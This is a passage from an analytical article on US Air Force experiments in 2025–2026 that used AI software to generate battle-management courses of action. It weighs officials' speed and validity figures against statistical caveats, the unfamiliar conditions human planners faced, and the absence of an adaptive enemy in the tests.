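| Time for one set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Time per option | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |
| Options in the set | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Speed, according to Ohlund | not given | not given | 16 |
| Number of options, according to Ohlund | not given | over 6,000 in an hour, for each of two tools | 30 |

The first three rows agree because they all come from the general's example. Ohlund's figures must describe something else. If the software took eight seconds and was 16 times as fast, people would have needed only about two minutes, but one battle manager told DefenseScoop that his crew took about ten. A sixteenth of 16 minutes is one minute, so Ohlund's figure may include the time a person spent reading the recommendations and choosing one. This is a guess, and Ohlund attributed the speed to the machines.

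The thirty-fold figure is just as hard to explain. At the general's rate, people would write about 11 options in an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times as many. The figure may be an average across all the tools, or it may come from a comparison with several human teams combined.

These ratios don't measure how much time the software would save a commander, because someone still has to check the plans. If checking takes a minute per option, generating and checking ten options takes ten minutes and eight seconds, which is only 1.6 times as fast as the people's 16 minutes. The two most productive tools generated about 300 options per problem, which would take five hours to check at that rate. The software ranked its options, so a person might need to check only the first few. The value of the extra options then depends on how often the software ranked the best ones first, which the Air Force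 hasn't reported.

### 97 per cent against 48

In the September 2025 experiment, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Ohlund also described the software as "up to 90% faster". A cut from 19 minutes to under one is about 95 per cent or more, so the 90 per cent figure too may include some human time.

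The percentages set a minimum for the number of plans tested. If each is a simple share of plans, rounded to a whole number, the best tool must have produced at least 29 plans, because no smaller number can give 97 per cent, and the people must have produced at least 21. If these minimums are the true numbers, 28 of the tool's 29 plans were valid, compared with 10 of the people's 21. If the plans were also independent of one another, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, even allowing for the choice of the best of seven tools.

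But a crew's plans for the same problem are not independent. If the crew misreads a missile's range, that mistake may ruin every plan that uses the missile. Twenty-one plans from three crews would therefore be much weaker evidence than 21 plans from 21 crews.

The comparison is also between the best tool and the typical person. If six tools were each 80 per cent reliable and wrote 30 plans each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent by luck alone. Seven teams supplied tools in September, and the scores of the other six are not public, so the average across all seven could be anywhere from about 14 per cent, if every other tool failed completely, to 97 per cent. The best human crew may also have done much better than 48 per cent.

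We also cannot calculate how often the people would have left a commander without a workable plan, because that depends on whether their errors were independent. Suppose a crew offered three options, each with a 48 per cent chance of being valid. All three would fail 14 per cent of the time (0.52³) if their errors were independent, but 52 per cent of the time if they shared the same mistake. Even when at least one option was valid, the commander would still have to recognise it.

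The judges are another source of uncertainty. In *MA-Bench*, a different test of military planning, four qualified planners marked the same work (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, two judges who each passed half the plans would agree on about 71 per cent of them. That much disagreement could hardly explain the whole gap between 48 and 97, but it could change either figure considerably.

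The 97 per cent figure also describes the software's own plans. The Air Force hasn't published a score for people who used the tools in September, although human-machine teams are the programme's stated purpose. By the rule that applied to the submarine aids, a person would improve on a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time only if they were more than 32 times as likely to correct a bad plan as to reject a good one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point.

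### Why the people did badly

Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but they also had to plan for ships, spacecraft and electronic warfare. They had an hour for the problems and were under constant pressure to decide. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Experience is a reason to trust someone's judgement when it includes practice on similar problems, and these participants had little such practice.

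The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally use classified networks with real performance figures for each weapon. The companies' software wasn't cleared for those networks, so everyone worked from unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets that listed missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People often forgot or misremembered these figures under pressure, while the best tools retained all of them.

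The winning company had also prepared the briefing for its software by putting the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. The software's planning time of under a minute doesn't appear to include this work. Human planners might also have done better with a tidy, searchable version of the briefing. A third group, given that version but no planning software, would have shown how much of the software's advantage came from better planning and how much from finding the right figures more easily.

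These caveats explain a good part of the 48 per cent, but the result still matters because officers in a real war would also face unfamiliar combinations of forces, and software that can use an unfamiliar spreadsheet immediately would help them. The experiment is much weaker evidence that software can plan better than a practised crew doing its usual work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

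### An enemy that does not answer

An officer at the July 2025 event called its scenario "generic red versus blue", with friendly aircraft crossing to the enemy side, attacking and leaving. The situation changed during the simulation, and the crews had to keep up with new tasks. But no published account of the 2025 experiments describes an enemy that observed a plan being carried out and adapted to defeat it. The reported scores measure whether plans were workable, not how often they beat an opponent.

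A small experiment by Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues shows why this matters (*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, 2026). They generated 50 artificial scenarios and kept the friendly plan fixed in each. In a simple combat calculation, the friendly side won 46 of the 50 against one randomly generated enemy plan. It won 41 when the enemy could generate eight plans and use the one with the highest quality score.

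Even this enemy didn't study its opponent. The score reflected a plan's general effectiveness, cost and risk, regardless of the friendly plan it would meet. An enemy that searched for weaknesses in a particular plan, as the Go adversary did with KataGo, could do much more damage. The scenarios and the combat calculation were far too simple to predict how large the effect would be in a real campaign.

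### The events of 2026

In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH combined the three decisions from the 2025 events into one process. Software from different companies identified possible actions, chose weapons and then wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that with the tool his team could finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one participant's estimate, after a week of practice. Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

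Errors accumulate when the steps are joined. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes between them, all three are right only 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of the time. Even if each step is right 97 per cent of the time, a chain of all 13 battle management decisions would be free of error only about 67 per cent of the time. People checking the work between steps could improve on that, but would slow the process.

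The next event took place in July 2026, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each trial as it happened, but gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said that the work had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choosing when the result depends on what others choose, and that the programme was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to problems with no perfect answer. Later events may therefore include a more capable enemy, although the report on the July event doesn't mention one.

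No fuller data on these events appear to have come out by early December 2026. Almost all the figures come from programme officials or the public affairs office of the wing that hosts the programme, so independent analysts could not yet check them.

### The part of command that DASH tested

The experiments tested whether people and software could produce workable options from a known set of data under time pressure. Software can probably do this much faster than people, and the best tool in September 2025 also did it more reliably than people working outside their specialities. Staff officers spend a lot of time on this kind of work. Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer who will "package the options for the general".

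The general still has to choose between workable plans, and a workable plan can be a bad one if it uses up missiles that another unit will need tomorrow or risks widening the war. None of the published scores measures whether people or software picked the better of two valid plans. The planners also did not have to discover most of the facts for themselves, as a submarine crew must.

*MA-Bench* comes closer to that kind of work. Its 20 language models read 10 to 12 documents, some of them contradictory, about an invented crisis and wrote the analysis that a staff produces before proposing a plan. The best model met 62 per cent of the experts' requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the success rate was 58 per cent for facts stated in one document but 33 per cent for judgements that a planner has to infer. The models did particularly badly at identifying what the commander would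 need to know before deciding. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not give the task to human staffs, so the scores can't show whether officers would have done better.

Anticipating a particular enemy is even further off. In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that the service plans to use the same AI planning tools for the enemy side in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes him as saying that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for friendly forces. He suggested that AI might help by imitating individual commanders. It would need evidence of how a real commander makes decisions, and China, the opponent under discussion, has not recently fought a major war that the US could observe.
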